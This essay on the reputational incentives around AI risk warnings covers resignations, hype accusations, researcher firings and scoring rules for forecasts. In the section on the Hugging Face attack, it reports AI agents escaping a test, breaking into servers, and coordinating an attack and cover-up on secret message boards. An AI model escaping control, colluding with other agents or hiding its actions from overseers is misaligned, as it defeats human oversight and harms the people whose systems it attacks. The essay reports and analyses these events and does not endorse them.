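Money is a weaker motive for most individuals. Charities have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, so people who take AI risk seriously can find jobs and may be reluctant to decide the danger isn't real. But AI companies usually pay much better. Coxon left Anthropic about two months before it sold shares to the public. Soon after his post, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to join METR, the non-profit evaluator.

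Whether a warning raises or lowers someone's standing depends on who their peers are. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. Someone who agrees with that many colleagues is unlikely to be isolated at work. Other audiences are less receptive. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking a question about extinction activists at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and hearing the audience laugh. The AI researchers surveyed for *Crying wolf* worried more about criticism for warning of unlikely dangers than for warning of likely ones.

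### Are AI companies advertising?

Critics with little else in common accuse AI companies of promoting their products by calling them dangerous. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) predicts a "magical age" and says that everyone selling the story of extinction "is selling you something". In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the industry imposed this story. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complains that the story draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

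In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign that itself considers rogue AI a serious risk, Jones (2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for AI companies' self-criticism that makes their products sound powerful. He says the public can no longer tell whether a company is warning of a real catastrophe or promoting a coming share sale. He adds that companies may want regulation because it raises their rivals' costs.

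The accusation that warnings about AI risk are marketing makes little sense for people who resign. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) points out that nobody has explained how someone who attacks a company on his way out is doing its marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The accusation also makes little sense for academics and charities, which have no AI products to sell.

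Insincerity is more plausible among executives, who can warn about AI and keep building it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, and called for slower development. But Futrelle notes that most of the measures he proposed were voluntary, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that Sam Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Delaying a share sale is expensive, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though a company can have several reasons to delay.

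Companies have historically preferred to frighten people about their rivals' products. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had animals electrocuted in public to show that his competitors' alternating current was deadly. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, uses the example to argue that saying your own product might kill everyone would be a strange way to sell it. But an AI company can come closer to Edison's approach by warning about AI in general and presenting itself as the careful developer.

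Warnings could also help AI companies without anyone intending it. Investors who hear that a technology might overpower humanity may conclude that it is powerful enough to be profitable. This effect is hard to test, because the same advances in AI that attract investors also frighten researchers. Even if we could prove that an executive was exaggerating for money, we would learn little about the size of the danger, since people with no financial stake have reached similar conclusions.

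### From GPT-5 to the Hugging Face attack

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after heavy publicity, and many users found it disappointing. Officials in Washington took this as a defeat for people worried about AI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

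For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published that December, MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. One was relieved to have more time, but others were frustrated that politicians had stopped listening. They still believed the danger was real, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

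Russell's reply is sound, since a danger can be worth preparing for even if it is decades away, but it doesn't excuse the dates given by people who had warned that AGI was close. Still, GPT-5 had not proved them wrong. It had set records on several tests, and much of the disappointment was about technical faults and OpenAI's decision to remove its older models. The interviews are limited evidence that these people lost standing, because Sacks and Krishnan already opposed strict regulation and may just have found a convenient argument.

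Sceptics were gaining confidence. Marcus wrote that one of his main claims, that making language models larger would not lead to AGI, had "gone mainstream". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* treated Daniel Kokotajlo's later forecast dates as a reprieve.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in early 2026, Marcus accused people who said AGI was near of harming their own cause. He argued that they had wanted to slow AI down, but had given AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He thought this encouraged the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to demand military uses of AI that Amodei had refused. Marcus also feared that nobody would listen when real AGI arrived.

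He may be right about the publicity, but he offers little evidence that the warnings changed what officials did. A government that wants better weapons has reason to be interested in AI without any warnings about extinction. His case also rested partly on progress being slow. In a 2025 passage he quotes, he argued that AGI within two or three years was implausible because AI still failed at basic reasoning and could contribute little at the level of human scientists. The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 count against that argument.

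Opinion turned again in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had taken part, planning the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Coxon posted less than two weeks after the investigation came out. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

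The attack was relevant evidence, because people who warn about AI have long said that it might escape human control. But Lichtenberg suggests two other reasons why the public listened to Coxon. The first is that many people had already turned against AI companies over data centres. In a recent poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices, but neither concern is a reason to expect extinction. The second is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim, true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it.

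These causes are hard to separate because they all happened at the same time. Still, it seems clear that the reward for the same warning can change enormously within months, for reasons only partly connected to the danger.

### Did sceptics pay for underestimating AI?

Marcus remains a prominent critic, although he dismissed a forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt that proved correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he also counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He graded them himself, but he had made them in advance.

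Ed Zitron doesn't seem to have lost his audience over the errors described in Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu is not especially hostile to sceptics, and found in 2022 that well-known futurists were also generally wrong. The AI researchers whose survey answers about mathematics were wrong by decades had even less to fear for their reputations, because the error was in their median answer and couldn't be attributed to any one of them.

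By contrast, Todd says that when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many people immediately accused him of falling for company hype. His view now looks too cautious, but people who had expected less progress were not criticised at the time. Some have since voluntarily admitted their mistake, and Croxton used one such admission, "I was seriously wrong", as a headline in November 2026.

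These cases suggest that the penalty for underestimating AI has been light, but there are only a handful of them, and critics have had just a few months to point out the sceptics' mistakes. Underestimating progress is also different from failing to predict a catastrophe, and no catastrophe has followed. Sceptics might face a much heavier penalty after one, provided people survived to criticise them.

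### Have people cried wolf about AI?

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said in 2024 that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems that did not end the world. Hastings-Woodhouse asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved wrong, and received none that met her standard.

She did find some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls on AI models of a size that companies had already released without disaster. But a proposal to regulate something isn't a prediction that it will cause a catastrophe. Another popular example is OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Hinton's 2023 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years can't be proved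 wrong before 2043.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that her search for failed warnings wasn't thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of her followers shared her views. A larger problem is that undated warnings can't fail, so finding no failures doesn't show that the warnings were accurate. She does accept a deadline for the movement as a whole. If AI capable of overpowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, she thinks it will be fair to say that the movement's members cried wolf.

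Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people concede too much when they rush to deny any false alarms, because they imply that even one would be shameful. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a needless warning, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack, which is equivalent to the social threshold of 1%.

One reader replied that the neighbours may have less at stake than the shepherd. If an attack would be only ten times as bad for them as getting out of bed, they will stop coming long before the ninety-ninth false alarm, and then warnings won't help the shepherd either. A similar mismatch can arise with AI, where a forecaster who cares greatly about future generations will want to warn of risks that seem too small to bother most of her audience. She can still warn them, but she shouldn't assume that people who ignore her are irrational.

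In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander defends people who repeat a warning as a danger grows. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 milligrams, and later against 500. The patient mocks her for being wrong every time, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks critics make the patient's mistake when they laugh at people who wanted safety tests for each new size of AI model.

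How much trust a warner should lose when no disaster follows depends on the probability she gave. Suppose she says each new step carries a 2% risk of disaster, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance she is right and a 50% chance there is no risk. After three safe steps, the listener should lower the chance that she is right only to 48.5%. If she had said 98% each time, he should lower it to less than one in 100,000.

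The calculation is right, but it protects only forecasters who stated a low probability beforehand. A doctor who gives the same warning at every dose will also be right eventually, even if they know nothing about the drug. Alexander's comparison also assumes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. People who expect control methods to improve just as quickly can reject that assumption.

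Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who takes the risk seriously, was more worried about how the public would react. In 2023, after leading scientists and politicians began talking about extinction, he warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the alarm of 2023 could look silly by 2028, as *The Limits to Growth* now does to many people, and leaders might refuse to listen just as the risk became acute. He recommended saying openly that the danger could be more than a decade away.

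Readers objected that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Both sides were partly right. After a single disappointing model in 2025, officials declared the warnings refuted, but a year later AI had improved so much, and behaved so badly, that the declaration looked premature.

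Recht objects that charts and simulations now give forecasts of doom an "illusory objectivity" and exclude anyone without technical training from decisions that are really about values. He also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because AI companies are spending vast sums to bring about the progress these scenarios describe.

A plan can still be an excellent basis for a forecast. Someone who has seen a bridge's blueprints and budget can predict the result better than someone who hasn't. Recht's argument is more useful against the assumption that people who predicted progress correctly must also be right about catastrophe, because companies are trying to make AI more capable but aren't trying to lose control of it. (Recht goes further and says they want a machine god to rule the Earth.) His complaint that these forecasters gloss over their errors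 is unfair to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who published theirs. Mistakes are also easier to catch in numerical forecasts than in general warnings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can dismiss a researcher, which is a harsher penalty than criticism. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter a week later, they denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on such information, and that the decision to dismiss them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

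Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

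OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. The dispute is about sharing information, so it isn't evidence that the company punishes public predictions of disaster, but it could still discourage people from speaking. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers say former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI's account is true, employees who can't see the evidence may decide it is safest to say less. At Anthropic, Hubinger was still in his post two months after saying the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence.

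### What do these incentives do to warnings?

Some people who warn about AI avoid dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to argue that AI could kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to say when this might happen. He may be protecting his reputation, or he may not know. Hastings-Woodhouse addressed the reputational risk explicitly, and tentatively suggested that people worried about AI make fewer and less specific forecasts, because this would leave them less open to accusations of crying wolf.

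Forecasters who give a date are also rewarded with attention. People who defended the title *AI 2027* said that a title without the year would have attracted less attention. The title did attract a lot of attention, but it also drew criticism when the forecasts changed.

Vague and heavily qualified probabilities are easy to find too. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" would cover both 11% and 90%. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried this estimate among dry qualifications in a long post, and suspects that such a calm tone makes people doubt that researchers believe what they say. If so, a forecaster who hedges to avoid seeming alarmist may seem insincere instead. Shlegeris may have hedged simply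 because he was uncertain.

A difference between people's public and private statements would be better evidence that fear of ridicule changes what they say. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He was in a position to know, but he is one witness with a strong view, and he didn't name the people he described.

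Silence about unlikely risks is the hardest effect to document, because a warning that nobody gives leaves no record. Grace thinks that people who see real dangers probably keep quiet to avoid using up the movement's credibility on a false alarm. The experiments in *Crying wolf* make this plausible, but they used imagined warnings. Nobody seems to have counted the real warnings that AI researchers decided not to give.

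A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* wished that someone prominent would say both that superintelligence would kill everyone and that it was a long way off, so that at least one person would still have credibility if it didn't arrive as early as others predicted. But the commenter doubted that credibility works that way. That doubt fits what happened after GPT-5, when officials made little effort to distinguish people who had predicted imminent AGI from those who had not.

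If penalties discourage cautious people more than reckless ones, the public will hear too much from those with little to lose. Hinton and Coxon spoke most freely after they resigned, and members of the protest group Stop AI have accepted arrest for blocking OpenAI's offices. These cases fit the theory, but Hubinger and the employees who signed the July letter spoke out while still working in the industry. A fair test would compare what the same people said before and after they left.

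## Can scoring rules correct the incentives?

A proper scoring rule is a score that forecasters cannot improve by exaggerating a danger or playing it down. If their reputations depended on such a score, most of the incentives described so far would lose their force. The two proper scoring rules in common use both require the forecaster to state a probability as a number.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

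The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, her average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first part, p(1 − p), which is due to luck. The second part is zero only if q = p, so she does best by saying what she believes.

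Without the squaring, the rule would encourage forecasters to understate small risks. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the risk was 5% would lose 0.095 on average by forecasting 5% but only 0.05 by forecasting 0%.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On average it comes to

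−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Raising q reduces the first term at a rate of p/q and increases the second at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). These rates are equal only when q = p, so forecasters again do best by reporting the probability they believe.

When the true risk is 5%, the average penalties are as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | unlimited |
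| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.293 |

Ignoring a small risk of disaster barely affects a forecaster's average Brier score. In a tournament that paid $1,000 per point, a forecaster who believed the risk was 5% but said 0% would lose $2.50 on average, and almost any fear of looking foolish would outweigh that loss.

The Brier score also ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 20%, although the public would be better off hearing 20%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, people who hear 20% will rightly take it, and people who hear 0% won't.

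Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% faces an unlimited penalty if the disaster happens. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forecaster who says 0.5% has an average penalty of 0.270, lower than the average for 20%, even though 0.5% would also persuade the public to do nothing.

Statisticians disagree about whether an unlimited penalty is a good idea. Supporters say it makes forecasters think carefully about every possibility, while opponents say it makes them pick tiny probabilities arbitrarily to avoid it (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*). After a disaster, the penalty would be 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million and 11.5 for a forecast of one in 100,000. Hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart, yet the gap of 2.3 is as much as an honest forecaster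 would expect to lose on eleven or twelve questions with a 5% risk.

The choice of scoring rule can change who looks skilful. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide range of proper scores on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly with the score used.

An organiser who knows what the errors cost the public can build those costs into the score. In the earlier example, a forecaster who said more than 1% would lose $10 billion every time, and one who said less would lose $1 trillion if disaster struck. Lerch and colleagues note that any measure of a user's gains and losses produces a proper score in this way. But this score penalises forecasts of 2% and 90% equally.

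### When honesty stops paying

Both proofs assume that the forecaster wants the best average score, which isn't true if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose two forecasters believe a disaster has a 5% chance and one of them says so. If the other says 4%, she will win if the disaster doesn't happen, which she believes is 95% likely. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes several ways of choosing a winner that reward misreporting even when everyone else is honest.

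Forecasters can also improve their averages by choosing easy questions, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better) has a reason to avoid an event that she knows has a 30% chance, because even her best forecast, 30%, would score 0.21 on average. An honest forecast of 1% for a very unlikely disaster would score only about 0.01 on average, so anyone who answers enough of these questions will look very skilled. Organisers can prevent this by comparing people only on questions that they all answered.

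Selective checking is a more serious problem. Suppose someone is w times as likely to score the forecast after a disaster as after a quiet period. Under either score, the forecaster's best answer is then

wp/(wp + 1 − p).

If w is 10, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% should say 34%. If w is one half, perhaps because the disaster might bankrupt whoever pays her, she should say 2.6%. Nobody could pay her after human extinction, so in that case w is zero and she should say 0%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a similar example, in which someone estimates the risk that a firm will collapse but will be paid only if it survives.

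A government that couldn't afford to check every forecast could still reward honesty by scoring a random sample, because the chance of being scored wouldn't depend on the outcome. But even a proper score applied to every forecast leaves forecasters a reason to exaggerate if an early disaster would bring the reward forward.

### How to judge forecasts of extremes

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened, as people naturally want to, recreates the forecaster's dilemma. Tichy recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened.

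Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance of disaster in 800 cases and a 10% chance in 200 others. Disaster happens in 8 of the first group and 20 of the second. Her average forecast for those 28 cases was 7.4%, so a reviewer who looks only at them may conclude that she missed the disasters. Her average for the other 972 cases was 2.7%, and a reviewer who looks only at those may call her alarmist. Reviewers can see that her forecasts were calibrated only if they group the cases by forecast.

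This requires enough forecasts in each group. Tichy notes that narrow groups show more detail but make it harder to tell an error from bad luck. No grouping will help with someone who has given only three warnings.

Weighted proper scores can also emphasise extremes. They give more weight to certain questions, whatever the answer. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that a river will rise above 3 metres, above 4 metres, and so on. The organiser would score every answer and give the most weight to the highest levels, even on days when the river stays low. Multiplying a score by ten whenever a disaster happens would make it improper, for the same reason that checking it ten times as often in those cases would.

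Lerch and colleagues tried this on their simulated perfect forecaster, on the extremist who adds 2.5 to every forecast, and on a third forecaster who always gives the long-run range of outcomes. The table shows average penalties when they forecast probabilities for the whole range:

| | Perfect | Long-run range | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, all cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| Ordinary score, largest 5% of outcomes only | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
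| Weighted score, all cases | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |

The weighted score shows that the extremist is a poor forecaster, even though the extremist wins if the reviewer looks only at large outcomes. But the score differs little between the perfect forecaster and the one who knows only the long-run range of outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores usually have little advantage over ordinary ones. They can mislead when the sample contains no extreme events, because whoever gave extremes the lowest probability gets the best weighted score. A sample is most likely to lack extreme events when it covers the rarest disasters, for which people would most want such a score.

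### Scores that favour one kind of error

A proper score gives the lowest average penalty to a perfect forecast, but real forecasts are never perfect. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that common proper scores often penalise errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other.

Their main results concern forecasts of a whole range of outcomes. Suppose a river's height will follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Two forecasters get the average right, but one doubles the standard deviation and the other halves it. Under the logarithmic score, doubling adds 0.32 to the average penalty and halving adds 0.81. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for every possible height, doubling adds 0.09 and halving adds only 0.05.

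The true chance of a flood 3 metres above average is about one in 740, but the forecaster who halved the standard deviation puts it at about one in a billion. An agency that used the second score would prefer her to a colleague who had doubled the standard deviation.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern among ten leading forecasters of American COVID-19 deaths. The four with the widest forecast ranges ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the other score, while the four with the narrowest ranges ranked an average of 1.75 places lower.

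But Buchweitz and colleagues also prove that, for counts of independent events such as eruptions in a decade, the logarithmic score penalises overstating the rate more than understating it by the same factor. The same is true of yes-or-no forecasts of rare events. If the true risk is 5%, saying 10% adds 0.017 to the average penalty, while saying 2.5% adds 0.010. The Brier score also penalises overstatement more. So a forecaster who isn't sure whether a small risk is twice or half her best estimate can't assume that a proper score penalises the two errors equally.

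### How long does it take to build a track record?

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. A year without the disaster is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times more likely if the first forecaster is right than if the second is. After ten such years, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 1.1^10, or about 2.6 to one, so someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should be about 72% confident in her. Reaching 20 to one takes about 31 years without the disaster.

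A disaster is ten times as likely under the second forecaster's view, so if one happens, it cancels the evidence from about 24 quiet years. Forecasts of rarer events take even longer to test. With forecasts of 0.1% and 1% a year, it would take about 330 quiet years for the evidence to favor the lower forecast by 20 to one.

A better scoring rule can't speed this up much. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of these odds. Lerch and colleagues cite a classic statistical theorem showing that, for a given risk of a false verdict, no test distinguishes two such forecasts better than one based on the odds.

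Scoring forecasts for more cases can show sooner which of the two forecasters is better. If each forecaster gave the same probability for 31 unrelated volcanoes as for one, a quiet year at all 31 would be as informative as 31 quiet years at a single volcano. But this works only if the risks are independent, and nobody can find 31 unrelated versions of a risk such as nuclear war.

### Taleb, Ioannidis and Tetlock

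Some critics think scoring is the wrong way to judge forecasts of extreme events. The dispute intensified during COVID-19. In 2020, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued that forecasting of the pandemic had failed. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, and especially criticized forecasts that had greatly overestimated the need for hospital beds. They recommended that modellers predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number and keep checking their models against what happened.

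Ioannidis had also made the opposite error. In March 2020 he published a scenario with about 10,000 American deaths, assuming that 1% of the population would be infected. More than a million Americans eventually died of COVID-19.

In a reply to Ioannidis, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and two co-authors argued that single-number forecasts are misleading when losses can be extreme. If 99 out of 100 outbreaks kill 1,000 people each and one kills 10 million, someone who always predicts 1,000 deaths will be exactly right 99 times, yet the average toll is about 101,000. Her record would be a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. In Taleb's view, the case for acting early against a new epidemic depends on how bad it could get, so failed forecasts of the death toll do little to weaken that case.

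Taleb and his co-authors also attacked superforecasting as a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, and two colleagues replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that assessing extremes was never the aim (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve short-term forecasts, and the organisers chose questions whose answers seemed 10–90% likely to be yes.

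Tetlock and colleagues think the two approaches are compatible. Better forecasters can catch the same share of events with fewer false alarms, and society can decide separately how many false alarms it will accept. They illustrate this with rough estimates based on the tournaments:

| Share of events caught | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False-alarm rate, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
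| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

The figures also suggest a limit to the argument, since better forecasters would add little for someone who wants to catch almost every disaster, as Taleb does for the worst risks. Even superforecasters would then have a false-alarm rate of 90%, meaning that they would raise the alarm in 90% of the cases where no disaster follows.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that their methods probably help less as events become rarer. They say nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle extreme risks, so nobody knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. A good score on questions with a 10–90% chance is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

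Their best reply is that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some claims of danger are frivolous and limits his argument to risks that could spread through a whole system. But people have claimed that genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, pose risks of that kind. Without some judgement of how likely each danger is, anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome could veto any technology. Taleb is right that a forecaster's score on ordinary questions can't justify ignoring an extreme risk, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which extreme risks to spend money on reducing.

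All three sides would prefer forecasts that cover a whole range of outcomes to forecasts that give a single number. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can learn by checking those forecasts.

### Questions that can be answered sooner

One partial remedy is to score forecasters on nearer-term events that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest, for example, that small naval clashes in the South China Sea could be early signs of a war between China and the United States.

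Suppose a forecaster gives such a war a 5% chance. She thinks a clash would come first in 60% of cases that lead to war, but would also happen in 20% of cases that don't. If there is a clash, she should raise the chance of war to about 14%, and if there isn't, she should lower it to 2.6%. A tournament can check how well she predicted the clash, but not her figures of 60% and 20%, which determine how much she should revise her forecast of war. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so good scores on those questions may not settle the disagreement about extinction.

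In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They argue that better methods would be worthwhile even if the improvement were modest and limited to the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake.

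Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, such as the number of deaths if a government does nothing. This protects an honest forecaster from the preparedness paradox, since a heeded warning no longer makes her look wrong. But nobody can score the forecast if the condition never comes true, as happened with Imperial College's projection of 510,000 British deaths.

Conditional forecasts may mislead people about a policy's effects even when the forecasts can be scored. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

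Suppose, for example, that a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mask rule, the severe one would kill 200,000 people and the mild one 50,000, and the rule would cut either figure by a fifth. If the government has an 80% chance of imposing the rule in a severe epidemic and a 20% chance in a mild one, the forecaster should expect 136,000 deaths with the rule and 80,000 without it. A careless reader would conclude that the rule increases deaths, when the forecast is higher only because the government is more likely to impose the rule in a severe epidemic.

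Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the rule immediately and nothing else changed. That is the right question for a policymaker, but nobody can ever fully answer it from events, because the same epidemic never occurs both with and without the rule.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions such as whether a catastrophe will happen. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess of their median is her own best estimate of the truth. The organiser pays her soon after everyone has answered, so the method works even for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

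They tested the idea in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. They told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to the five closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group heard that the organisers would draw the winners at random. The table shows each group's median error, where zero is the third group's average and lower is better:

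| Prizes depended on | Best guesses | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses and slightly worse for the whole range. This is encouraging, since both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters rather than one another. They probably expected the superforecasters to be right, and the organisers scored the superforecasters against the truth. Two teams that know they are only predicting each other might behave differently.

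The questions also weren't about rare disasters. Lehmann cites a 2025 report by Atanasov and colleagues that a similar method, which scores people against a combination of others' forecasts, improved judgements of low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. In a second study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters gave fairly similar estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Lehmann treats this as a demonstration of the method, because nobody could observe the true effects.

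A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that everyone can win by giving the same wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If all of them say zero without doing research, none can gain by changing her answer. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer and knows that at least one person is working hard. They also recommend keeping the teams anonymous so that friends can't coordinate.

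People do sometimes coordinate on false answers. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that paid players of a repeated game for matching reports. The players soon learned to agree on untruthful answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. This was a harsh test because the game made cheating unusually easy and honesty required no effort. Still, after reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet.

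For warnings of catastrophe, the greatest danger of reciprocal scoring is that it will encourage herding. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that a risk is 5%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%. She will earn the most by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will probably find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But on average only five would find it, and the median wouldn't move much unless they persuaded many of their teammates.

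People can check whether a forecast is consistent even when they can't check it against the truth. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) discusses whether forecasters obey the laws of probability, and whether they give similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has made a mistake that anyone can point out today. But a forecaster who says 10% for both dates, or one in a million for both, would pass that test.

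## Which other institutions would hold forecasters to account?

A scoring rule works only on people who state probabilities and let someone score them. Most people who talk about disasters in public do neither. The easiest way to hold them to account is to write down what they said and check it later.

### Public ledgers

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists 37 predictions about AI and marks each one as closed or open. According to its *Methodology & scope*, the Archive closes an entry when the date has passed and the prediction has failed, or when its author has retracted it. It does not include predictions that come true. It also excludes sceptics' claims that AI will never do something, because every entry must name a year or a short period. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* quotes the Archive's founder, Patrick Grady, as saying that its purpose is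 "neither ridicule nor vindication", although its web address plays on the story of the boy who cried wolf.

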